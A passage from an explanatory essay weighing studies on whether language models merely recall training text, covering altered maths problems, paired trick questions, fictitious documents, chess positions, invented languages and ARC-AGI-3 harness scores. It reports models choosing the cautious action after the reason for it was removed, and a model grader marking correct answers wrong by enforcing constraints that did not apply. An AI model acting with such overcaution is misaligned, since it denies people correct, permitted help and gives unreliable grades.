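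The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in half of those eight models. Making mistakes when multiplying large numbers is a real weakness, but it does not show that a model had been reciting. The larger numbers also make the 21 out of 25 less convincing. Every model took the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have easier sums, nearly all of the models would do better on them.

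The remaining falls seem to have different causes. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the fall disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, showed a fall only with the original prompt format, and large numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two models' falls other than patterns learned in training.

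The fall was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small fall reliably. The result also may not hold for larger or newer models, because all the models tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none was recent.

### Facts that may or may not matter

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause to a problem instead of changing a number. The clause seemed relevant but was not meant to affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in that comparison, went from 94.9% to 63.0%.

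*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports an attempt to repeat this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with added clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. They then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed.

In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which might well lead a careful solver to change the total. In an accepted clause, four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which cannot affect the number of children.

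On all 945 questions, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. On the 117 that passed the check, they fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The same was true of the GPT-4o version that was current when the Apple paper came out, so progress in newer models cannot explain the result. The models seem to have mostly treated the extra fact as something they were meant to use, as pupils often do when a teacher mentions something in a problem.

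The rerun used 117 questions, so it could easily have missed a fall of a few points. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses and a second model accepted 36%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is unclear, although the falls vanished under either standard. Apple's clauses may also have been better than Claude's. Still, citing the 65% figure as proof that models can't reason requires first showing that the added facts were really irrelevant.

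### The car wash at fourteen distances

The car wash question from February 2026 is easier to alter cleanly because the short distance favours walking, while the purpose of the trip requires the car. *The Model Says Walk*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and two independent co-authors, varies both.

The first experiment used seven models with public parameters, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI, so the researchers could read probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. They ended each prompt with "Final:" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "walk" or "drive". The score was the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so a positive score means that the model was more likely to answer "walk".

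They did this for two errands, getting the car washed and buying coffee, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model whose answers depend on the purpose of the trip should favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its scores should stay below zero. For coffee, its scores should start high, because walking makes sense when the shop is near, and fall as the distance grows.

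In all seven models, the scores for the two errands fell in much the same way, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash scores were lower by a roughly constant amount, so the models did take the purpose of the trip into account, but only as one consideration to weigh against the distance. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 450 to 1 and walking to the car wash by about 11 to 1. Needing the car at the car wash reduced the odds by a factor of about 40, but the model still favoured walking. At 1 kilometre, it favoured driving to the car wash.

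Six of the models made this mistake at 100 metres, the distance in the researchers' basic version of the question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference also weakened as the distance shrank, and even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1, so a small change was enough to make it favour driving. If the researchers had tested only the viral question, it would have appeared to be the one model that understood the problem.

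This is good evidence about the models' immediate answers, but weaker evidence about what they can do when they write out intermediate steps, because the method reads the answer before the model has generated any text. Word association alone could also explain the shift, since the car wash prompts mention a car, the coffee prompts do not, and "car" and "drive" often occur together.

The same researchers put a broader set of 500 prompts to 14 models, and the results suggest that the car wash is an unusually hard case. When something had to be physically present at the destination, the models averaged 61.5%. With other kinds of hidden constraint, such as a shop that does not offer the service, they averaged between 82% and 93%. They scored 70% when the misleading cue was strong and 84% when it was weak.

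### One hundred pairs

Those 500 prompts share a flaw with most collections of trick questions. If the right answer is nearly always the more cautious one, a model can score well by always choosing the cautious answer. Someone who always says "drive" will get the car wash question right without considering where the car is.

For their main experiment, the researchers therefore wrote pairs of questions. A hidden constraint applies in the first version, and a small edit removes it in the second. For example, one edit changes "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp usually isn't, so the sensible choice changes too. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

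Five raters from a trained pool of 22 judged each version, and no rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version. Of 141 candidates, 100 qualified. The researchers finalized each batch before testing any model on it, then presented every version to ten models seven times, with two labelled options to choose from.

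Two rates summarise a model's answers:

- *p*_A is how often the model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies (A stands for "active").
- *p*_R is how often it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint.

A good model has a high *p*_A and a low *p*_R. The difference, *S* = *p*_A − *p*_R, is called selectivity. It is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that ignores the constraint, whichever action it prefers.

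Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Its accuracy is *p*_A on the first and 1 − *p*_R on the second, so the average is (*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R)/2, or (1 + *S*)/2. The last row of the table is a hypothetical model that always picks the cautious option.

| | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity *S* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
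| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, so on an ordinary test it would have a perfect score and beat the human raters. But in 18% of its answers to the edited versions, it acted as if the constraint were still there. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18, or about 0.82, compared with 0.87 for the raters, and it ranks fourth among the models instead of first. GPT-5.4 would also do well on an ordinary test, at 92%, but it kept the cautious answer in almost a third of the cases where the reason for it was gone.

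The imaginary model in the last row also gets 100% on the first versions, so a right answer to an unpaired question is weak evidence of understanding. The unpaired score exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between two error rates, *p*_R (applying a constraint that isn't there) and 1 − *p*_A (missing one that is). For Claude Opus 4.6, that is half of 0.18, or 9 percentage points. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so unpaired scoring overstated how well each of them did.

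Testing without pairs can also make a prompt look more effective than it is. On the earlier set of 500, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of prompts it got right in all ten attempts by 9 points. On the pairs, the same instruction hardly changed *p*_A and raised *p*_R by 5 points, so the model became slightly less selective. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable raised *p*_R by 31 points and barely changed *p*_A. Of the twelve combinations of prompt and model that the researchers had planned to test, only one produced a statistically reliable gain, of about 4 points.

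This raises the question of whether Jo's four-step prompt succeeded earlier simply by encouraging the model to recommend driving, since every trip in that test required the car. The model's written steps did mention getting the car there, which counts in its favour, but a matching question about buying a gift card at the car wash would have been a better check.

Other collections share the problem. The questions from Wu and colleagues all contain a trap, as do the 100 brainteasers in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), such as whether to search online for repair steps when the internet connection is down. Of the eight models tested on *BrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%. Low scores on such tests still reveal failures, but high scores are harder to interpret because a model that treats every question as a trick would do well.

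Automatic grading can also hide the difference. In one check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark answers and told it which constraint each scenario was about. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong because it enforced the constraint where none applied. When the instructions left out the constraint, all its marks were correct.

New raters would probably score slightly below the human score of 0.87, because the ratings that produced it were also used to remove scenarios on which people disagreed. The model's two kinds of error also differ in severity. Advising someone to walk to have new tyres fitted is worse than advising them to drive to fetch a lamp, because the tyres can't be fitted without the car, while the driver still gets the lamp. A high *p*_R reflects the milder error, in which the advice would work but departs from what people prefer.

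How often a model correctly changed its answer after an edit of a word or two bears on the strong parrot claim. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81 of the 100 scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 88 and Llama 4 Scout in 41. Word associations might account for some of this, since "couch" probably appears near "van" more often than "lamp" does. But to account for all of it, they would have to favor the right answer in dozens of pairs with nearly identical wording, across errands, office tasks and travel plans. That is possible for any one pair, but it becomes harder to believe as the number of pairs approaches 80.

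The results on scenarios like the car wash support the claim better. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, as one would expect if the phrase "close by" simply made walking a more likely answer. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right. The fame of the original question may have helped them, though it would not explain why Claude usually changed its answer when the constraint was removed.

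### Real and invented documents

Another way to test for recall is to keep the questions but change the facts, so that the model can't rely on its background knowledge. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, started with the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They wrote 12 questions for each article, then produced ten fictitious versions of it by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

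The replacements had to follow rules, such as keeping events in the same order and making related figures add up. If the original text had fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers of injured and dead had to sum to the new total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. Some questions had answers stated in the text, while others required arithmetic, working with dates, or some other inference.

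Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. The most relevant questions here need reasoning and have answers that change with the document. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions of these questions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every fall was statistically significant. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 15.7%, is the result for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions. It is the largest of 27 results across nine models and three kinds of reasoning, and its margin of error runs from about 6 to 25 points. Quoting only that figure in the abstract is a form of cherry-picking, even if an innocent one.

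Across all the questions, the differences were smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, scored 95.7% on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones. The other gaps ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. The same numbers can seem reassuring or alarming depending on the measure, since Claude's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points but its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Tighidet and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. If the models were answering from memorized facts instead of the document, their mistakes on an invented version of the Apollo article should often match the true facts about Apollo. Depending on the model, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world answer.

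So familiarity helped, but rarely through simple copying. One plausible reason is that a real document gives the model two sources for the same fact, the text and its own memory, and it can use either to correct the other, whereas an invented document gives it only the text. People have the same advantage when they read about a subject they know, and without a human baseline we can't say whether losing it reduced the nine models' performance more than it would reduce people's. Invented names may also be harder to process, since a tokeniser tends to split unfamiliar words into more pieces.

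Another experiment replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy dropped as the share of replacements approached half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. Unfamiliar names alone would not explain this recovery, since adding more of them should have kept lowering accuracy. Documents that mix true and false statements about something real seem to pose a separate difficulty, because the text conflicts with what the model has learned.

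Reasoning did not close the gap either. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out intermediate steps, was about 15 points more accurate than its sister model on the real reasoning questions and 12.6 points more accurate on the fictitious ones, so its accuracy depended slightly more on familiar material.

### Reworded exam questions

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and copies of it are all over the web. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 MMLU questions, from law, history, mathematics and three other subjects, in two ways. The paraphrase put the question in different words. The indirect version also replaced the names of the main people or things with descriptions. Both versions were meant to require the same knowledge and have the same correct answer as the original.

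Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B scored highest on the originals, at 83.3%, but its score fell by about 14 points on both rewritten forms. One would expect this pattern from a model trained on many of the original questions.

But some of the results behind the averages are odd. GPT-4o's score rose by almost 9 points on the paraphrases, which GPT-4o had written, and was unchanged on the indirect versions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the originals right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so such a low score from a reasoning model is more likely due to a technical problem, such as a program failing to read its answers, than to a lack of knowledge of school history. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its breakdown by subject implies an average of 66.0% on the originals and a fall of 11.5 points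 on the indirect versions, but its breakdown by model gives a fall of 7.0 points.

Scores fell most in law and ethics, by almost 20 points each, but these results have a more basic problem. The answer to a legal question can depend on a single phrase, and a rewrite that drops or softens that phrase produces a different question. Describing a person or doctrine without naming it also adds a step, because the model must first work out what the description refers to. The study by Reddy M and Karmakar is therefore weak evidence that these older models relied on familiar wording, and it doesn't reliably measure how much they did.

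### What a partial fall supports

When tests used new numbers or invented facts, models mostly lost only a few points of accuracy, or none. When they answered incorrectly about fictitious documents, they rarely gave the real fact instead. If the strong parrot claim were true, accuracy should have fallen towards guessing wherever the wording no longer pointed to the answer, and models should have kept giving the old answers.

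The size of the fall can mislead, however, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a model can recall the answers to a share *r* of the original questions, and gets all of those right. It works out the rest with success rate *g*. On altered questions of equal difficulty it can recall nothing, so it scores *g* throughout. Its score on the originals is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, which gives

*r* = (original score − altered score) / (1 − altered score).

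Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the original documents and 92.3% on the altered ones. If recall alone explained the difference, *r* would be about 0.44. The model could have memorised the answers to 44% of the original questions and still shown a gap of just over 3 points, because it could have worked out most of those answers anyway. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised little. The evidence of ability is the 92.3% score on the altered questions, which is very hard to attribute to memory because those documents describe things that do not exist.

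A model can earn some of that score without reasoning. When a question asks for something stated in the text, the model can find the answer by matching words in the question with words in the document. A sceptic can explain those answers this way, but the explanation does not extend easily to sums and dates that nobody had written down before.

There is decent support for the weaker claim that models do better with familiar material and partly depend on it. MemoReason found the effect in all nine models, with the same documents and rules in both conditions. A company that tests a model on well-known public examples and then uses it on private records should therefore expect somewhat more errors than the test showed.

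Other drops in accuracy support neither claim. A model with a sound method will also do worse if the new version has larger numbers, an ambiguous clause or a botched paraphrase. Before attributing a drop to recall, a researcher should give both versions to people, or at least check that the wrong answers look like recalled ones. Few of the studies gave both versions to people. Checking the wrong answers takes little work, and in MemoReason it ruled out the simplest explanation.

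Mirzadeh and colleagues hold a position between these two claims. They write that what models do "goes beyond naive memorization of words" and includes matching more abstract reasoning steps, but falls short of formal reasoning. On that view, a model could recognise Lena's apples as a "multiply, then subtract" problem, fill in the new numbers and get 47, as many pupils do. Changing only the numbers does not distinguish this matching from reasoning, since both lead to the right answer. To distinguish them, a test would need a problem whose steps are also unfamiliar.

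## Tests with unfamiliar rules and situations

When a test only changes the numbers in an old problem, the steps for solving it stay familiar. A harder test uses situations, or whole sets of rules, that the model's training text did not cover. If the model still does much better than guessing, its success is hard to explain by recall or word association. But developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate how much a question differs from anything in it.

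One way to estimate whether a model has seen a test item is to use a public record as a stand-in for the training text. A chess position that has come up in thousands of recorded games is probably in the training text, while one that appears in no record is probably new to the model. Positions can then be ranked from common to rare. The weakness of this method is that rare items usually differ from common ones in other ways too.

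Researchers can also invent the rules, such as the grammar of a language that nobody speaks. The full set of rules is then almost certainly new, though individual rules may not be. Alternatively, researchers can keep the questions secret until the test. This prevents a model from memorising the answers as long as nothing leaks, but the questions may still be of a familiar kind, such as ordinary algebra problems.

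### Fifteen hundred chess positions

Chess has fixed rules and, by a well-known estimate, about 10⁴³ possible positions, so most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to sort positions by familiarity. Their stand-in for the training data was a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They built three sets of 500 positions:

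- Common positions each occur at least 1,000 times in the database. All of them come from well-studied openings.
- Near-familiar positions result from ten random legal moves by each side. None is in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game.
- Random positions have the kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board. Many could never arise in a real game.

Each model received the position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and had to name the best move. A chess engine, Stockfish, then measured how much the move gave away, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns):

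loss = min(max(0, *e*₁ − *e*₂), 1000)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the engine's evaluations before and after the move, from the moving player's point of view. A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one with a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

| Model and reasoning effort | Illegal moves: common | Near-familiar | Random | Average loss: common | Near-familiar | Random |
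|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(The GPT rows use moves written as start and target squares, and the other two rows use standard chess notation. The pattern was the same in both.)

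Every model did worse as the positions became stranger. Even with illegal moves left out, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort did no better on the random positions than a program that picks legal moves at random. Pleiss and colleagues give more weight to the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. A person who knows how a bishop moves may need longer on a strange board, but should still move it correctly.

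In one of the random positions, White's king was under attack. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 at minimal effort suggested illegal moves that left the king under attack, and GPT-4o's move was also illegal. At moderate effort, GPT-5 answered the attack with a knight capture, which was legal but gave up a winning position.

### What else is different about a random board

That example points to a problem with the comparison. A player whose king is under attack ("in check") must end the attack immediately, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not allowed. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions but in only two of the 500 common ones, so the common positions hardly tested this rule. A model that moved every piece correctly but ignored check would make almost no illegal moves in the common positions and many in the random ones, even if it had memorised nothing.

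Pleiss and colleagues break the results down this way in an appendix. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards came in positions where the model was in check. GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves in about 22% of the random positions where it was in check and about 1% of the others. But even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% on the near-familiar boards to 52% on the random ones.

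Good moves may also be harder to find on a random board. The study included Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself. Its average loss was about 4 centipawns in its best category and 54 in its worst, almost fourteen times as much. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the loss on random positions was about sixteen times the loss on common ones. Leela's practice games presumably contained few random positions either, so unfamiliarity may have hurt it too. Still, Leela never trained on human games, so a ratio of that size is clearly not a sign of having memorised them.

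The study has no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts detected checks with error rates below 1%, even when unfamiliar letters stood for the pieces. That task was much simpler than reconstructing a crowded board from a line of text and then choosing a legal move. A more useful baseline would give chess players the same lines of text and no board. I expect they would make quite a few illegal moves.

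### With more time to think

Most of the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the table mainly reflects quick answers. Pleiss and colleagues tested only GPT-5 at two settings. At the higher setting, its illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4% on the random boards. On the near-familiar boards they fell from 21% to none in 500, so the true rate is probably below 0.6%. None of those positions is in the database, so recalling recorded games cannot explain why every move was legal.

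Pleiss and colleagues are more pessimistic, and infer that written reasoning in its current form mainly amplifies memorisation. Reasoning widened the relative gap, with the loss on random positions going from about 16 times the loss on common ones to about 25 times. They calculate that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% on common positions but only 3.8% on random ones.

The ratio is a poor basis for that. More reasoning cut the average loss by about 550 centipawns on random positions and by less than 50 on common ones. The ratio rose because the loss on common positions was already small and became tiny. A model that played the openings perfectly would have an infinite ratio however well it played elsewhere. The per-token figures have a similar problem. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random one. But people also think longer about unfamiliar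 boards, and we don't take that as a sign that they are reciting.

The study's claim about slowing progress also depends on the reasoning setting. Average loss fell by 33% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 14% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the 14% drop is for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. Moderate effort reduced GPT-5's loss by a further 72%.

Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves on random boards is partly due to a length limit. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and it reached the limit on 200 of the 500 boards. In each case it had begun to reason in ordinary prose, although the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Without the answers that were cut off, the rate is 54.3%. That is still high, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

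These objections leave a narrower finding than the study's abstract suggests, but it still matters in practice. Models that answer quickly apply familiar rules much less reliably on strange boards. One model that reasons at moderate length still breaks the rules about one time in eight, and nearly all of these errors occur when its king is in check.

### Languages that nobody speaks

A new chess position still follows familiar rules. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented the rules as well. They described made-up languages to the models in plain English, without giving examples of correct output to imitate. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones.

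They tested five configurations: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with thinking switched on and off. Each configuration produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules, including an ordinary English story for comparison. Searches of several large training collections found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before.

One set of prompts addresses the objection that unusual material in a prompt tends to influence the answer. A conversation that mentions baseball will probably go on to use more baseball words, whether people or models produce it. The researchers put a list of letter pairs that are rare in English into two prompts. One included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. The other presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

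| Model | Ordinary story, no list | List merely shown | List assigned as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.566 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.006 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, thinking on | 0 | 0.021 | 0.629 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

(The first three rows leave out any text around the story, and Llama's row covers its whole output.)

For GPT-4o, the last two columns differ by a factor of nearly 300, whereas they would be similar if exposure to the list were enough. The list slightly affected the ordinary stories, but how the model uses the pairs depends mostly on the purpose stated in the prompt.

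This is a good control for echoing, though it doesn't exclude every surface explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts differed in more than the role of the list. A model might also have learned a crude habit of reusing whatever follows a request to write in a new language. And the measure counts only letter pairs, so a meaningless string of them would score very well.

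The second family of rules is harder to satisfy by repeating patterns from the training text. The models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark it with the ending *-qw*. A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Words near each other in ordinary writing are usually related, so this instruction works against one of the strongest patterns in the training text. Zimmerman and colleagues found that, in every model, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter version, but the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

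The best evidence comes from translation tasks, because they have answer keys. In one task, the first invented language marks the past, present and future with *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz*. The second marks the past with *-jx*, the present with *-kz* and the future with *-qw*. A verb ending in *-qw* therefore has to end in *-jx* after translation, and a model that copies the ending turns the past into the future. The translation has to meet about fifteen such requirements at once, covering tense, word order, family relationships and a metaphor.

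All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but an answer could do that just by using the right sort of endings. Qwen with thinking on sometimes matched the key character for character, which a guess would practically never do. The strong parrot claim predicts that accuracy on a newly invented language should fall to about the level of guessing, and it did not in this test.

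Qwen with thinking on did much worse on a second translation task, whose correct answer is mostly numbers and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. It had a median of 0.65 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The next best was GPT-4o at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama were at 0. Zimmerman and colleagues think that models learn functions such as marking tense together with the familiar forms that express them, and have trouble separating the two. They call this speculation, but it would also explain why the models were relatively good at adding odd verbs to English and much worse at abandoning English altogether.

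### The weak result for Llama

Llama was the only one of the five models that had not been trained to follow instructions after pre-training. It used slightly more of the letter pairs when they were assigned as a language than it did in an ordinary story, but the difference from when the pairs were merely shown could be due to chance. Its results did move in the right direction on the verb task and the easier translation.

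Llama may have treated the prompt as text to extend rather than as a request, in which case the result is little evidence of what it could do. Alternatively, the ability may depend on the later training that the other models had. Zimmerman and colleagues expected Llama to be weakest and still conclude that the strong parrot claim fails for models like it, but the evidence for that is much weaker than for GPT-4o or Qwen.

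This matters for Bender and Koller's 2020 argument about meaning, which concerned systems trained only on the form of language. Llama is the closest of the five to such a system. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a claim about today's chatbots than against the argument that originally supported the parrot metaphor.

Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is enough to reject the strong parrot claim, but they say it is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding or even of reasoning. They examined only outputs, which cannot show what kind of internal representation produced them. A model might also form a useful abstraction but usually fail to use it, which would fit the results of the second translation task fairly well.

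### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes with no description of its rules, unlike an invented language. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or what the goal is, and has to try things, form a theory of the game and revise it.

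Some of the games are public, and the foundation keeps others hidden for testing. ARC Prize says this hidden set prevents memorisation. That is a fair claim about the particular games, although testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on the developer. But the *type* of game may not stay unfamiliar, because anyone can play the public games and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones.

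The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number needed by people who are new to the game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best person's result, but under that standard one unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so the human figure of 100% is a reference point and not the average participant's result.

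The best AI systems scored 0.26% when the benchmark launched, according to ARC Prize (2026). Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1% as a sign of how poorly models generalise. Eight months after launch, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Many smaller models still scored far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

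Part of this rise comes from the test setup. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one step to the next. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also carries over the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
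|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than the same model's score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

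So a low score can reflect the harness as much as the model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without special settings allows a fair comparison between companies. The standard harness is better for ranking models, but a low score in it doesn't necessarily show that a model is bad at learning rules. A person who is good at learning rules would also do badly if they forgot their train of thought after every move.

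The jump from 7.8% to 99.9% that circulated in September came from comparing GPT-5.6 in the standard harness with GPT-6 in the other one. TNW notes that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for two months.

### How the models play

In its notes on one game, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand to record the level, the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the position of each control. It wrote plans as sequences of operations, such as extending one mechanism before retracting another. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is hard to explain by word association, since the games contain no text and the model had to discover what each action did.

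Results from an open system support the same point with less risk of leaks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a Qwen model that ran without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games. During play it could learn only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules and the hypotheses it had ruled out. Some of its entries used parameters that Frieder had improved beforehand by reinforcement learning, so it may have benefited from practice at working out rules, though that is different from already knowing the rules of a particular game.

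Results on the public games deserve more caution. Zeng and colleagues reported 99% on them in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program. They reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the higher score. They disclose this, but it is a mild form of selection. Anyone building a harness can also study the public games first.

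In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, because he had long argued that AI would need such models. He also said nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize largely agrees about the limits. The games are deterministic and have definite goals, and ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

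### Whether models generalise, and how far

The chess and language studies seem to contradict each other because they set different standards. Zimmerman and colleagues ask whether a model *ever* does something that surface patterns can't explain, so a few exact translations are enough to show that it does. Pleiss and colleagues measure how average performance changes as chess positions become less familiar, and a few brilliant moves wouldn't affect that result.

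Each study's data would support the other's conclusion under the other's standard. If the standard is whether generalisation exists at all, GPT-5's 500 legal moves in 500 unrecorded positions are clear evidence of it in chess. GPT-4o's score of 0.06 on the second translation task is a collapse, like its play on the random boards, if the standard is how far generalisation reaches. Written reasoning also made a large difference in both studies. Qwen scored 0.65 on the second translation task with thinking on, but no higher than GPT-4o with thinking off.

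Someone who wants to use a model on unusual legal contracts or a rare machine needs to know how far it generalises, and an existence proof won't help much. An existence proof is more useful for testing the claim that language models can only ever recombine familiar wording, because a single counterexample would refute it. That result would remain valid, while measurements of how far models generalise describe particular models at particular settings. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March were badly out of date by September.

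## Evidence from training text and from inside the model

The strong parrot claim is about how a model produces its answers, and different processes can produce the same answer. Tests with altered and invented problems make simple recall unlikely, but a sceptic can always propose that the model has a larger store of examples or a better way of matching them. Researchers can narrow the possible explanations further by searching the model's training text and examining the numbers inside the model while it runs.

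### Searching the training text

Most companies keep what they train on secret, so this research relies on models with public training data, such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. These models are weaker than the leading chatbots.

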